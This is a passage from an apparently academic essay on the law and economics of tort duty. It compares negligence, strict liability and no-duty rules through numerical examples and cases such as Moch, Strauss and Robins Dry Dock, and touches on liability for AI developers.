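| Strict liability | 13 | 84.5 | 104 | 0 | 188.5 |
| Negligence | 17 | 144.5 | 136 | 68 | 212.5 |
| No duty | 20 | 200 | 160 | 200 | 160 |

External benefits are now twice the residual harm, and negligence produces higher welfare than strict liability, as Hylton's theory predicts. A no-duty rule produces the lowest welfare of the three, even though its scale of 20 units is the closest to the ideal 21.

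The reason is that Hylton's graph leaves out the added harm when an actor stops taking care. When he removes the duty, he lowers the actor's private cost curve by the cost of care but leaves the social cost curve where it was, although it should rise with the harm per unit. In this example, harm per unit rises from 4 to 10. Dropping maintenance on the 17 units that the firm would fly anyway saves 51 and adds 102 of harm. The three additional units are worth 4.5 to the firm and 24 to outsiders but do 30 of harm, so they also reduce welfare. With these costs, the no-duty rule would beat negligence only if the external benefit exceeded 25.5 per unit, which is more than the firm gains from its most valuable unit.

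A no-duty rule does better when carelessness is less dangerous. Suppose that expected harm is only 3.5 per unit without maintenance and 0.2 with it. Maintenance still barely passes the Hand test, because it costs 3 and prevents 3.3 in expected harm. Under negligence the firm flies 17 units and welfare is 277.1, while with no duty it flies 20 and welfare is 290. Skipping maintenance on the first 17 units now lowers welfare by only 5.1, and the three extra units add 18.

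Hylton's conclusion can therefore be right, but his stated condition, that external benefits far exceed external costs, is not enough. The external benefit must be large even compared with the harm a careless actor does, and care must be worth little more than it costs. The first example meets Hylton's condition if harm is measured for a careful actor, yet the no-duty rule still fails.

### Paying the firm directly

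A no-duty rule saves the drone firm the 3 per unit it would have spent on care. A government could keep the duty and pay the firm the same 3 per unit. The firm would still fly 20 units, but it would maintain its drones. Welfare would be 296 instead of 290 in the low-harm example, and 220 instead of 160 in the original high-harm version.

A no-duty rule encourages more activity by letting actors save money on care. Reasonable care prevents more harm than it costs, so whenever the rule leads an actor to abandon such care, the added harm to victims exceeds the actor's saving, whatever the numbers. In the low-harm example, victims lose 3.3 for every 3 the firm saves, and in the high-harm example they lose 6.

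That payment also equals the cost of care, whatever the size of the benefit. An activity with a huge external benefit and cheap precautions would therefore get much less than one with a small benefit and expensive precautions. A direct subsidy can be set to match the benefit. In the low-harm example, paying 8 per unit with negligence still in force leads the firm to fly 25 units and raises welfare to about 307.5.

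The direct payment also has to be the right size. Under negligence the firm still ignores residual harm, so the ideal payment is the external benefit minus that harm. The subtraction hardly matters when residual harm is 0.2 per unit. When residual harm is 4, a payment of 8 leads the firm to expand to 25 units, four too many, and welfare is 212.5, the same as with no payment. A payment of 4 yields the ideal 21 units and welfare of 220.5. Alternatively, the government could combine strict liability with the full payment of 8. The firm would then pay for all the harm it does and receive the full value of the good it does, so it would choose the best scale in both examples.

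The best economic argument for the no-duty rule over a subsidy is that the taxes that fund a subsidy have their own costs, such as discouraging work. A subsidy of 3 on each of 20 units takes 60 of public money. In the low-harm example, the subsidy is better than the no-duty rule by 6, so its advantage disappears if raising the money costs society more than a tenth of the sum. In the high-harm example, the advantage disappears only if that cost equals the whole sum. Also, a judge can declare that there is no duty, but only a legislature can enact a subsidy.

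As a middle way, a court could keep the duty but reduce damages. Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat have proposed adjusting damages to reflect how much harm an actor should be allowed to leave with others. Hylton (2006), in *Liability Externalities and the Law*, answers that more careful rulings on causation, or fewer mistaken verdicts, would be a better way to secure any gain. The original drone example supports his doubts. Under negligence, a careful firm pays damages only if a court holds it liable by mistake, so a discount helps it only in that case. A discount above 70% also makes carelessness cheaper than care, just as a protected share below 0.3 did.

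### Social value as a reason to limit duty

Another argument for no-duty rules centers on fear of mistaken liability and does not depend on adding up costs and benefits. Geistfeld observes in *Social Value as a Policy-Based Limitation of the Ordinary Duty* that most of a negligence case concerns one defendant's conduct and the people it endangered. But a ruling for the plaintiff also affects everyone later in the defendant's position. He argues that judges should consider these people when deciding whether there is a duty, because no other element of the claim takes them into account.

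His test case is the host of a private party whose guest drives home drunk. In *Kelly v. Gwinnell* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered a head-on collision caused by a man who had been drinking at a friend's house. The hosts said they had served him two or three scotches, but the plaintiff's expert estimated the equivalent of thirteen drinks. The court accepted that liability might reduce the enjoyment and companionship of social gatherings, which many people consider important. It still imposed a duty on hosts, judging any such loss "well worth the gain" in compensation and deterrence.

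The Texas Supreme Court weighed similar concerns in *Graff v. Beard* (1993) and refused to impose the duty. It doubted that hosts could tell when a guest had drunk too much, citing a national study in which only half of the drivers above a blood alcohol level of 0.10% showed signs of intoxication. It was also unsure what a host must do about a guest who insists on driving, such as whether she must take his keys or disable his car.

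The Texas court thought that care by hosts was costly and prevented little harm. In the model, losing care matters least under those conditions. But if care is not worth its cost, a host who omits it is not negligent even without a no-duty rule. The no-duty rule adds certainty. A dissenting judge in *Kelly* feared that people unsure of their obligations would worry about lawsuits, and Geistfeld reasons that some would stop hosting. Even a careful host can face a frightening and expensive lawsuit, which the basic model leaves out because it assumes that careful actors never pay anything.

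Geistfeld quotes a website's advice to hosts in states that impose the duty. Some of the advice is about care, such as serving no alcohol in the last hour and finding beds for guests who should not drive. The rest is about the activity itself, such as inviting only close friends and family, or holding the party at a licensed restaurant. A no-duty rule removes the legal pressure to follow either kind of advice. Hylton argues that because duty is a question of law, a duty ruling suits situations in which uncertainty is especially harmful. He thinks rescue is one of these situations, but he is less sure that this reasoning justifies using duty to exclude unforeseeable victims.

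John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky reject this way of deciding duty. They argue that tort law exists to give a remedy to people whose rights someone has violated, and that a court should not withhold the remedy because liability would be bad for society. They would limit duty only for institutional reasons, such as deference to other bodies of law or the difficulty of trying the claims. Geistfeld replies that if the law protects physical security because people need it to run their own lives, it must also count the liberty of those who bear the duty. On this view, a judge may weigh the freedom to hold parties against the safety of the roads, but may not sacrifice a victim merely to make others richer.

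Geistfeld's reply answers the charge that weighing social value is necessarily utilitarian. It gives judges less help in deciding cases, since the courts of New Jersey and Texas considered much the same values and reached opposite results. It also gives little support to the subsidy argument, because his version excludes gains from extra output. His account of legal history also gives that argument little support. He explains that courts abandoned many old immunities during the twentieth century partly because other activities had long faced liability without apparent damage, which made it hard to believe that a particular activity needed protection.

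### Who gains and who pays

A person injured by an activity that benefits the public may get no more of that benefit than anyone else. *The Domain of Torts*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, bases a theory of tort law on who benefits from a risky activity. The theory holds that when the benefit is purely private, courts protect the victim against any unusual risk, however much the actor benefits. When the public benefits too, courts weigh the costs and benefits, as in the Hand test.

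The article's example of a private benefit is an inflatable bouncy house that a father puts up for his daughter's birthday. It blows onto a neighbor's porch and does $2,000 of damage. The chance of such an accident was one in 100, so the expected harm was only $20, far less than the fun was worth. The father must still pay if bouncy houses are unusual in the neighborhood. An airline gets the more lenient test when a briefcase falls out of an overhead compartment and injures a passenger, because redesigning the compartments would reduce a service that the public shares.

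This theory and Hylton's differ over the bouncy house. Hylton would compare the size of the external costs and benefits, while *The Domain of Torts* gives the father's private enjoyment no weight against his neighbor's safety. Both theories use public benefit mainly to explain why courts choose negligence over a stricter rule. But *The Domain of Torts* adds that courts and legislatures sometimes reduce damages, or grant complete immunity, when having to pay would discourage a useful activity.

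Critics object that such leniency is a subsidy that nobody voted for and that injured people pay for. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, describes lenient negligence rules as working like a subsidy for activities that judges favor on policy grounds. It argues that growth may benefit many people, but those injured by an efficient activity are left without recourse. The article would extend strict liability to people who delegate tasks that affect others to things incapable of human care, from dynamite to driverless cars. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* contains an economic version of the objection, that negligence rules themselves subsidize driving and dog-keeping.

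Whether negligence is a subsidy depends on the baseline. Hylton's 2024 article argues that the natural baseline is a community in which people impose roughly equal risks on one another. Negligence favors nobody there. Strict liability for a blaster corrects an imbalance in risk without favoring his neighbors, and it would be unnecessary in a town where everyone blasted equally. This is a reasonable defense of negligence among drivers, but not of a no-duty rule, which excuses carelessness and is a subsidy even from that baseline.

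An older reply is that victims are compensated by sharing in the activity's benefits. *The Domain of Torts* quotes *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), in which a New York court wrote that a neighbor harmed by useful machinery is compensated "by the general good, in which he shares". In the low-harm drone example, the town's residents gain 136 under negligence and suffer 3.4 of uncompensated harm, so nearly everyone comes out ahead. Replacing negligence with a no-duty rule brings them another 24 of benefit and another 66.6 of harm, while the firm gains 55.5. The residents are still better off than with no drones, but the change makes them worse off as a group unless competition passes most of the firm's gain on to them in lower prices. The losses also fall unevenly. If the town has 1,000 residents and the extra harm falls on ten of them, each resident gains $24 and each of the ten suffers another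 $6,660 of harm.

Strict liability combined with a direct payment for the external benefit would avoid this result. The firm would compensate the ten victims, and taxpayers would pay for the benefit that the whole town enjoys.

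## Where the basic model breaks down

The drone example assumes that a court can tell care from activity, that maintenance costs the same per flight at any scale, that the firm can pay whatever it owes, and that the firm itself causes the harm. Each assumption fails in some real cases. Some of these failures weaken the claim that negligence controls care but not scale, and others weaken the claim that a no-duty rule controls neither.

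### Where care ends and activity begins

Dari Mattiacci's *On the Definitions of Care and Activity Level* describes a man who cycles home from work. He can take a long, safe cycle track or a shorter, more dangerous route along the highway. If he uses the highway four days a week instead of one, he is doing more of a risky activity, but he is also neglecting a precaution, because the cycle track takes longer and makes an accident less likely. Both descriptions also fit a railway that runs extra trains. Each train adds risk, and canceling one is a precaution because it is a costly way to prevent accidents.

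Since every precaution fits both categories, Dari Mattiacci proposes defining care as the precautions a court examines when it decides whether someone was negligent, and activity level as those it leaves out. The claim that negligence ignores activity level then becomes true by definition, and the useful question is which precautions courts leave out. He argues that courts should skip precautions that prevent little harm and take a lot of evidence and time to check. A court can find out fairly easily whether the truck driver was speeding, but not what the view was worth to him or how often he checked his mirrors. Dari Mattiacci expects courts to examine more precautions as they get better at establishing facts.

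American courts may already control scale more than economists once assumed. In *Rule-Based Negligence and the Regulation of Activity Levels*, Gilles (1992) argued that they do so partly by making rules. According to Dari Mattiacci's summary, a court can judge a choice on the facts of the case or set out in advance when, where and how much of an activity is reasonable. The second method takes less work when the facts are hard to establish. For example, a court that cannot judge the value of one householder's bonfire could still hold that nobody should light one on a windy day.

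In the *Eckert* rescue case, too, the question was whether the man should have gone onto the tracks at all, not how carefully he did it. Dari Mattiacci cites a 1915 comment by the legal scholar Henry Terry that the court would have decided the other way if the man had been saving a kitten.

### Judging the decision to act at all

In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hurt a woman standing outside her house. The ball had cleared a fence whose top was 17 feet above the pitch and had traveled almost 100 yards. Two people who had belonged to the club for more than 30 years had never seen a hit like it on that ground, and the evidence showed that about six balls had landed in the road in 38 years. The House of Lords held that the club was not negligent.

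One of them, Lord Reid, thought the risk so small that a reasonable person could ignore it, though he also said the case was "not far from the borderline", as quoted in the High Court of Justice's *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020). *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* discusses another part of his speech, in which he did not think a court should consider how hard it would be to prevent the danger. If people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, he said, "then it should not be played there at all". Under the Hand test, a club could defend a substantial risk by showing that every precaution cost too much, but under Reid's test it would have to stop playing. His remark did not decide the case, since the club won, but it implies that a court can condemn the choice to play.

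In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania went further. Catherine Lance took the appetite suppressant Redux for several months in 1997 and died in 2004, within a month of being diagnosed with pulmonary hypertension. The packaging had carried a prominent warning about that disease. Her mother argued that Redux was so dangerous that Wyeth should never have sold it, and did not complain about the label. Wyeth replied that people harmed by a prescription drug could sue only over impurities or inadequate warnings.

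The court disagreed. It described a manufacturer's duty as a continuum that runs from a warning, through a stronger warning, to taking the product off the market. A company breaches that duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is "too harmful to be used by anyone". Because Wyeth had asked the court to end the case before trial, the judges assumed that the mother's allegations were true and did not decide whether Redux was that harmful. They also refused to grant drug companies immunity on policy grounds, because Wyeth had not given them enough evidence to judge how liability affects the development of medicines and they thought legislators were better placed to decide. Two justices dissented.

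Both decisions concern whether to carry on an activity at all, which is a cruder question than how much of it to do. At 17 units, the drone firm's flights are worth 195.5 and cost society 119 in maintenance and harm. A court that asked whether the firm should fly at all would find in its favor, even though the last four units cost society more than they are worth. The rule in *Lance* has the same gap, because a drug that helps a thousand patients passes even if doctors prescribe it to a million.

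Proving that someone did too much is even harder. Even if a court established that a driver drove a tenth more miles than he should have, only one mile in eleven would be excessive, and an injured pedestrian could hardly show that he hit her on one of those. Richard Posner also did not expect courts to compare whole industries, though the Hand test, taken literally, might require a judge to ask whether canals should replace a dangerous railroad.

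A judge can also stop such a claim before a jury hears it. Comment f to section 7 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which Ramakrishnan quotes, covers claims that merely making a product is negligent. It lets the court consider "competing social concerns and affected groups" when deciding whether to adopt a no-duty rule. Geistfeld reports that section 7 also accepts limits on courts' competence and administrative difficulties as grounds for denying a duty, but gives no guidance on how to apply them. Economists give much the same reasons for why courts do not address activity levels.

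A no-duty ruling on these grounds can be narrow. A judge might hold that a carmaker has no duty to stop making cars, while still requiring it to fit good brakes. The drone firm would respond to such a ruling as it does to an ordinary negligence rule. It would stop maintaining its drones only if the court held that it owed no duty at all to people on the ground.

The blurred line therefore weakens the claim about negligence, which describes what courts usually do, not the limits of what they can do. Ramakrishnan relies on this flexibility when he says it is more natural to treat the release of an AI model as a matter of care. The claim about no-duty rules is unaffected. If the firm owes no duty, no court considers whether it should have acted, so the rule removes even the limited control over scale that negligence provides.

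### Staying small to avoid the cost of safety

In the basic model, negligence makes risky activities too large. *Negligence and insufficient activity*, by Gilo and Ehud Guttel, argues that it can also keep them too small. In their example, a factory could prevent all its pollution by raising its smokestack for $120. At a low level of production it earns $1,000 and does $110 of harm to its neighbors. At a high level it earns $1,100 and does $130 of harm.

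When the factory is small, raising the smokestack costs more than the harm it would prevent, so the Hand test does not require it. The factory owes nothing and keeps its $1,000. If it expands, the harm exceeds the cost of raising the smokestack, and the factory has to raise it or pay for the pollution. It would then keep at most $980, so it stays small. The larger factory with the taller smokestack would be better for society, because it produces $980 of value and no pollution, while the small factory produces $1,000 of value and $110 of harm, a net of $890.

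Under strict liability the factory would expand, because it would have to pay for the pollution at either scale. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* makes this reply to Gilo and Guttel, who propose a new form of liability for doing too little. Their proposal must overcome the objection that people should normally be free not to act.

A no-duty rule would also make the factory expand, but without the smokestack. The table extends Gilo and Guttel's example to that case.

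| Rule | Production | Smokestack raised? | Factory's gain | Neighbors' uncompensated loss | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | High | Yes | $980 | $0 | $980 |
| Negligence | Low | No | $1,000 | $110 | $890 |
| No duty | High | No | $1,100 | $130 | $970 |

Here the no-duty rule produces $80 more welfare than negligence, because the larger factory earns an extra $100 and does only $20 more harm. This result depends on the pollution being hardly worth preventing. If the larger factory did $400 of harm, welfare would be $700 under the no-duty rule and still $890 under negligence.

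Excluding even a few of the neighbors could have the same effect as excluding them all. Suppose a tenth of the harm falls on people who cannot sue, and the court ignores that harm when it decides what care is reasonable. The court would then count only $117 of harm from the larger factory, which is less than the cost of the smokestack, so the factory could expand and pollute without owing anything.

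The drone firm could not gain by staying small, since its maintenance is worth the cost on every unit. Gilo and Guttel's argument applies only when the precaution has a fixed cost, as a smokestack or pre-release testing of an AI model does, and the profit from growing is smaller than that cost. If expansion brought in another $150, the factory would expand and raise the smokestack. Their example weakens the claim about negligence, because it shows that negligence can either increase or reduce scale. So a no-duty rule, though it still removes the reason for care, is not always worse than negligence.

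### Developers that cannot pay

The threat of damages deters a firm less when the firm is judgment-proof, meaning that its assets and insurance cannot cover everything it owes. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a powerful new model in one of two ways. One carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of property damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion.

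If the developer owns $900 billion, either disaster would bankrupt it under strict liability. Each release therefore gives it a 1% chance of losing $900 billion, an expected loss of $9 billion. The developer has no financial reason to choose the safer release, so it takes the extra profit from the other. The expected harm to everybody else is $10 billion with the safer release and $50 billion with the riskier one.

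Under negligence, a jury is more likely to clear a developer that chose the safer release. If that choice lowers the chance of a negligence verdict from 90% to 50%, the developer's expected loss falls from $8.1 billion to $4.5 billion, and it will choose the safer release unless the riskier one would earn at least $3.6 billion more. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers could make this case to its executives, whereas under strict liability they would have no comparable argument.

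The argument depends on jurors treating the two releases differently. After a trillion-dollar disaster, they might blame the developer whatever it had done. A developer that expected this would behave as it would under strict liability.

In Ramakrishnan's second example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety programs, called basic, advanced and comprehensive. The table shows what each would cost the developer, in millions of dollars. The last column assumes that a court would accept the advanced program as reasonable care.

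| Safety program | Price | Risk of catastrophe | Price plus expected harm | Developer's expected cost, strict liability | Developer's expected cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 50 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 |

The comprehensive program is best for society. Under strict liability, the developer buys the basic program instead, because cutting the risk from 1% to 0.5% would cost another $40 million and save it only $25 million in expected damages. Under negligence, it buys the comprehensive program, because doing so protects it from liability altogether.

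If the court required the comprehensive program, however, the developer would go back to the basic one, because basic precautions and expected damages would together cost $60 million, while full compliance would cost $200 million. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the stronger programs, but on his numbers the threat of damages could never justify spending more than $60 million.

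A shortage of assets weakens incentives much as a small protected share does. This developer could pay for only 2.5% of the catastrophe, so it behaves as if 97.5% of the harm fell on people who could not sue. Barring half the victims from suing might therefore not change its behavior, since the others could still claim $100 billion from a company worth $5 billion. But if a no-duty rule covered every victim, the developer would skip even the basic program, and expected harm would double from $2 billion to $4 billion.

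Compulsory insurance could restore some of the missing incentive. If the trillion-dollar developer had to insure itself against $5 trillion of damage under strict liability, an insurer would need to charge at least $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the riskier one. At those prices, the developer would save $40 billion by choosing the safer release. But the policy has to cover the worst loss, because with only $1 trillion of cover the premium would be about $10 billion for either release. The insurer would also have to be able to tell the two releases apart and be willing to sell such a large policy. Field evidence on bonds and insurance is a better guide than this arithmetic to how firms respond to such requirements.

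Liability insurance covers only what a developer legally owes. If a court or legislature decides that the developer owes some victims no duty, the premium will not reflect their losses, however much coverage the law requires.

Insolvency thus weakens both the claim that negligence liability leads firms to take reasonable care and the standard preference for strict liability. The claim that no-duty rules reduce care still holds where precautions are cheap, because even a firm with few assets would otherwise take them to avoid being sued. Where safety is expensive and the possible harm is enormous, a no-duty rule removes less incentive because insolvency has already weakened it.

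### Harm done by customers

Customers sometimes injure other people with the products they buy. A lawnmower can fling a stone into a neighbor's eye, and a customer can use a gun to commit murder. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, ask when the manufacturer should pay for such harm. In their model, manufacturers compete for customers, and both manufacturers and customers can make an injury less likely.

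They find that the manufacturer does not need to be liable if customers are strictly liable and can pay in full. In the earlier example, a product costs 10 to make, and spending another 2 on safety cuts expected harm from 9 to 3. Buyers who must compensate strangers behave like well-informed buyers who bear the harm themselves. Three of them buy the safe version at a full price of 15, just as when the manufacturer is strictly liable, so a rule that the manufacturer owed strangers no duty would not make the outcome worse.

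If buyers can pay only a quarter of the damages, the safe version costs them 12.75 and the unsafe one 12.25, so four people buy the unsafe version and expected harm rises to 36. In such cases, Hay and Spier favor what they call residual-manufacturer liability, in which the customer pays as much as he can and the manufacturer pays the rest. Because the two together then face the whole loss, the manufacturer makes the safe version, the full price returns to 15, and three people buy. Customers still take too little care when they use the product, because most of the cost of an accident falls on someone else.

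The same problem arises with customers who have money but are unlikely to be caught. A thief who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's records may be able to pay damages, but the patients can't collect them unless they find him.

Holding the manufacturer liable for injuries can backfire when some customers are far more dangerous than others. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make, and no customer could pay for an injury they caused. Ninety-nine percent of customers are harmless and value the product at $12.99. The other 1% each cause $300 of expected harm and value it at $310.01. If the manufacturer is not liable, the price is $10 and everybody buys. For every 100 customers, the total gain net of harm is $296.02. If the manufacturer is liable, it has to charge $13 to cover the average harm of $3. The harmless customers leave, the price rises to $310, and only the dangerous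 customer still buys. The total gain falls to one cent.

Whether manufacturer liability works better than customer liability alone depends on which customers stop buying when the price rises. If dangerous customers are more sensitive to price than others, they leave first and manufacturer liability works better. If they are less sensitive, it may work better or worse.

A similar problem affects safety features when manufacturers cannot tell which customers could pay damages. Customers who could pay would cover other people's accidents through the price of the standard product, and their own through damages. Competing manufacturers therefore offer them a separate version without that surcharge, but make it safer and more expensive than is worthwhile so that customers who cannot pay damages won't choose it. Hay and Spier conclude that manufacturer liability is still the better rule if enough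 customers are insolvent, but not if only a few are.

Requiring customers to carry insurance, or taxing the product, would bring the quantity sold closer to the right level. Neither measure alone would give manufacturers a reason to design safer products, so Hay and Spier suggest adding safety regulation or a negligence rule for manufacturers.

The case for holding only customers liable assumes that they are strictly liable, but most Americans who injure strangers are liable only if they were negligent. A careful driver, however rich, therefore has no financial reason to pay extra for a car that is less dangerous to pedestrians. If the carmaker owes pedestrians no duty either, the threat of damages does not encourage anyone to design or buy such a car.

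Hay and Spier leave open how far up the supply chain liability should go. Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a bomb made of fertilizer and diesel fuel, carried in a rented truck. Hay and Spier ask whether the fertilizer manufacturer, the fuel company and the truck rental firm should all have paid damages.

Their analysis barely affects the claim about negligence, because a careful manufacturer still ignores the residual harm and sells too much. But it does qualify the claim about no-duty rules. A no-duty rule for a manufacturer does little harm if its customers are strictly liable, can pay and are easy to find. If any of these conditions fails, strangers depend on the manufacturer's reasons to be careful, and a no-duty rule removes one of those reasons.

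## What courts say when they deny a duty

When judges explain why they are denying a duty of care, they seldom say they want to make an activity larger or smaller. In several of the best-known American cases, they worried mainly about how many people might sue. A rule made for that reason can leave a company with most of its incentive to be careful or almost none, depending on who can still sue over the same failure.

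### Dry hydrants and dark stairs

In the 1920s, a water company had a contract to supply the city of Rensselaer, New York, with water for its sewers, streets, schools and public buildings. The city paid $42.50 a year for each fire hydrant. Homes and factories bought their water separately. A building fire spread to a warehouse owned by the H. R. Moch Company and destroyed it. According to *The Failure to Supply Water During a Fire*, a page in an open online casebook on H2O, Moch alleged that the water company learned of the fire promptly and had enough water to fight it, but did not supply that water.

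The state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, rejected the claim. Cardozo (1928), in *Moch Co. v Rensselaer Water Co*, reasoned that the company had only withheld a benefit, whereas a careless driver sets a harmful force in motion. He also feared that if the company owed a duty to everybody who counted on the hydrants, a coal dealer who failed to supply a shop would be liable to the shop's customers.

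New York courts still use this distinction for contractors in general. The New York Appellate Digest (2015), which summarizes the state's appeal decisions, lists three exceptions in which a contractor owes a duty to outsiders: the contractor "launched a force or instrument of harm", the injured person relied on the contractor to keep working, or the contractor completely took over someone else's duty to keep a place safe. A water company that burst a main and flooded the warehouse would presumably fall within these exceptions.

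The ruling left almost everyone in Rensselaer unable to sue the water company for fire losses. The city could still sue on its contract, but its own buildings were only part of what might burn. Suppose a night watchman who raises the water pressure during fires costs $1,000 a year and prevents $10,000 of expected losses. If city buildings account for 5% of those losses, hiring him saves the company only $500 in damages, so it doesn't hire him. The company still had commercial reasons to maintain its pumps and mains, since customers would complain about dry taps, but it had much less reason to pay for precautions that matter only in a fire.

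The effect on scale is probably small. The city decided how many hydrants to rent, and a company that saves the cost of a watchman can offer only a slightly lower price. Cardozo was concerned with how many people a supplier would owe duties to, and he did not ask whether the city would rent too many hydrants or too few.

Later judges applied Cardozo's reasoning to electricity. In *Beck v. FMC Corp* (1976), workers sued the utility that had failed to supply power to their employer. New York's Appellate Division held that the utility owed them no duty, quoting Cardozo's warning that one relationship would bring a series of others, "inescapably hooked together".

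A much larger test came from the blackout of July 13, 1977, which left most of New York City without power. Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant, had no running water because his building relied on electric pumps. The next afternoon he went down to the basement, believing there was water there (Thompson 1983, *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co*). He fell on the stairs and sued his landlord and the utility, Consolidated Edison. Strauss had a contract with Con Edison for his own apartment, but the landlord had a separate one for the common areas (H2O, *The Man Who Tripped Down the Stairs*).

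In *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co.*, Kaye (1985) wrote for a 5–2 majority that Con Edison owed no duty to Strauss, who fell on the stairs during a power failure. She thought courts had to protect defendants from "crushing exposure to liability", and the power failure had affected millions of people. Judge Bernard Meyer, dissenting, objected that nobody had produced evidence that paying such claims would ruin the company.

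The line has some odd results. New York Appellate Digest's *Electricity-Supplier (Con Edison) Did Not Owe a Duty of Care* (2015) reports on a man who fell in a common area during another power cut. He was a shareholder in the cooperative that ran his building and bought the electricity, but the court still treated him as an outsider. His claim also failed because he did not know what had made him fall.

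Con Edison still kept more of its incentive than the Rensselaer company did, because its customers could sue over the blackout. In 1981, the same court had upheld a gross negligence verdict against Con Edison in a suit brought by a grocery business. Kaye observed that limiting claims to customers hardly made the company immune. The power that lights customers' apartments also lights the stairs, so precautions taken for customers protect everyone else. Similarly, good maintenance makes drones safer for excluded victims too.

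Precautions also seem to have been cheap. In the intermediate court's decision in *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co*, a judge who sided with the tenant thought Con Edison "could have fairly easily prevented the blackout". If so, liability for even a small share of the harm would have made precautions worthwhile for the company.

Limits on customers' own claims weaken this argument. Con Edison's terms of service, which state regulators had approved, made it liable to customers only for gross negligence, meaning a failure to take even slight care. It would therefore owe them nothing if it fell only somewhat short of reasonable care. The number of people who can sue matters less if they can win only in extreme cases.

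If Con Edison stayed careful, the model implies that barring claims by people like Strauss would not affect how much electricity it sold. The ruling would only move losses from the company to the people who fell. Nicholas Longo, for example, fell down the stairs of his apartment building on the night of the blackout, and a jury awarded him damages. In *Longo v. New York City Educational Construction Fund*, an appeals court followed *Strauss* and took away the whole award of $78,138.27.

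### Would liability drive out low-risk customers?

Hylton, who sees some no-duty rules as a way to let markets work undisturbed, defends *Moch* differently. He argues that if the water company had to pay for fire losses, it would have to charge much more than $42.50 a hydrant, especially if the town contained mansions or expensive commercial buildings. Owners of cheap properties would be paying for coverage that mostly benefited others. Some would be unable to afford the charge and would leave, which would raise the average loss among those who remained and push the charge up again. Economists call this adverse selection.

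In a hypothetical example, a company offers a year's water service to 90 houses and 10 warehouses, at a cost to the company of $20 per property. Supply failures cause an expected loss of $2 a year for each house and $82 for each warehouse, an average of $10 per property. Before subtracting that loss, the service is worth $28 to each homeowner and far more to each warehouse owner. Without liability, the price is $20, and each homeowner bears her own $2 of expected loss and comes out $6 ahead. With liability for all losses, the price rises to $30 to cover the average loss. That is more than the service is worth to homeowners, so they give it up, even though they would be compensated in full. Once they leave, the price for the warehouses rises to $102.

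Under a negligence rule, however, a careful company's price rises only by the cost of care. In this example, homeowners leave only if the company pays for more than three quarters of all losses. That is likely under strict liability, but not under negligence unless courts often find careful companies negligent or the company often fails to take care.

Discussing landowners, Hylton cites Mark Grady's argument that a duty to take precautions that need constant attention often works like strict liability in practice. Keeping up water pressure day and night is that kind of precaution. Even a well-run company might occasionally fail at it, and a court could call each failure negligent. The defense of *Moch* is therefore stronger than the simple model suggests, but it depends on how often such failures happen, and neither Hylton nor Cardozo gives a figure.

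The example also assumes that customers can leave individually, but Rensselaer's residents could not, because the city bought the hydrant service. Hylton argues that poorer properties could not support the higher taxes needed to pay for it. But a property tax takes more from a mansion than from a cottage, and if it rises roughly in line with the value at risk, the cottage's owner pays for little more than the cottage's own cover.

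Even when liability would drive out low-risk customers, a no-duty rule is justified only if the gain from keeping them exceeds the harm from any lost care. In the example, keeping all 90 houses is worth $540 a year, since each gains $6. Expected losses across all 100 properties are $1,000 a year when the company is careful. If carelessness doubled failures, the extra $1,000 of losses would outweigh the $540 unless the company saved more than $460 by being careless. The no-duty rule would make sense if other pressures kept the company careful, which is more plausible for a whole power grid than for fire-specific precautions at a waterworks.

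Hylton thinks *Moch* should apply only when the people who benefit from a contract form a large group that is difficult to define. A city's property owners fit that description better than two or three neighbors protected by a privately hired security guard.

### A damaged ship and a day without customers

In *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927), the people who could not sue had lost only money. Flint and his partners had chartered a steamship under a contract that required its owners to put it into dry dock at regular intervals, and the partners did not have to pay hire while it was there. In 1917, the dock's workers carelessly damaged the propeller, which kept the ship out of use for two more weeks. The owners settled with the dock, but Flint and his partners wanted compensation for the business they had lost.

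The US Supreme Court rejected their claim. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that someone who damages another person's property is not liable to a third party merely because that party had a contract with the owner that the wrongdoer didn't know about. He was defining whose interests the law protects, and did not discuss how many ships a dock should repair or how careful it should be.

Hylton uses the adverse-selection argument here too, and links the case to *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), an English contract decision under which a customer cannot recover lost revenue unless the other party clearly knew it was at stake. A dock that had to cover every customer's lost business would charge each shipowner for the average loss, including those with little business to lose. The argument is more convincing for docks than for hydrants because owners choose their own docks, the dock cannot see how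 valuable each charter is, and an owner with an unusually valuable charter can tell the dock and pay for quicker or more careful work.

The dock's incentive to take care depends on how much the owner can recover. Suppose the ship's time is worth $1,000 a day, the charterer pays $600 a day for it, and a careless repair causes $5,000 of damage and 14 days of delay. The total loss is $19,000. An owner who recovers the repair cost and the lost hire gets $13,400, or about 71% of the loss, and the dock will take nearly every precaution that is worth its cost. If the *Hadley* rule also bars recovery of the lost hire, the owner gets only $5,000, or 26%, and the dock will skip many of those precautions. Neither the no-duty rule nor the *Hadley* rule reduces care much on its own, but together they can.

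In the early 1980s, William Bishop developed another argument for denying claims like Flint's, which is that the claimant's loss may be larger than society's. Suppose a careless digger cuts the electricity to a café for a day, and the café loses $400 of profit. Most of its customers go to a café across the street, which makes an extra $340. Society has lost only $60, mainly because some people walked farther or went without lunch. The other $340 is a transfer from one business to its competitor.

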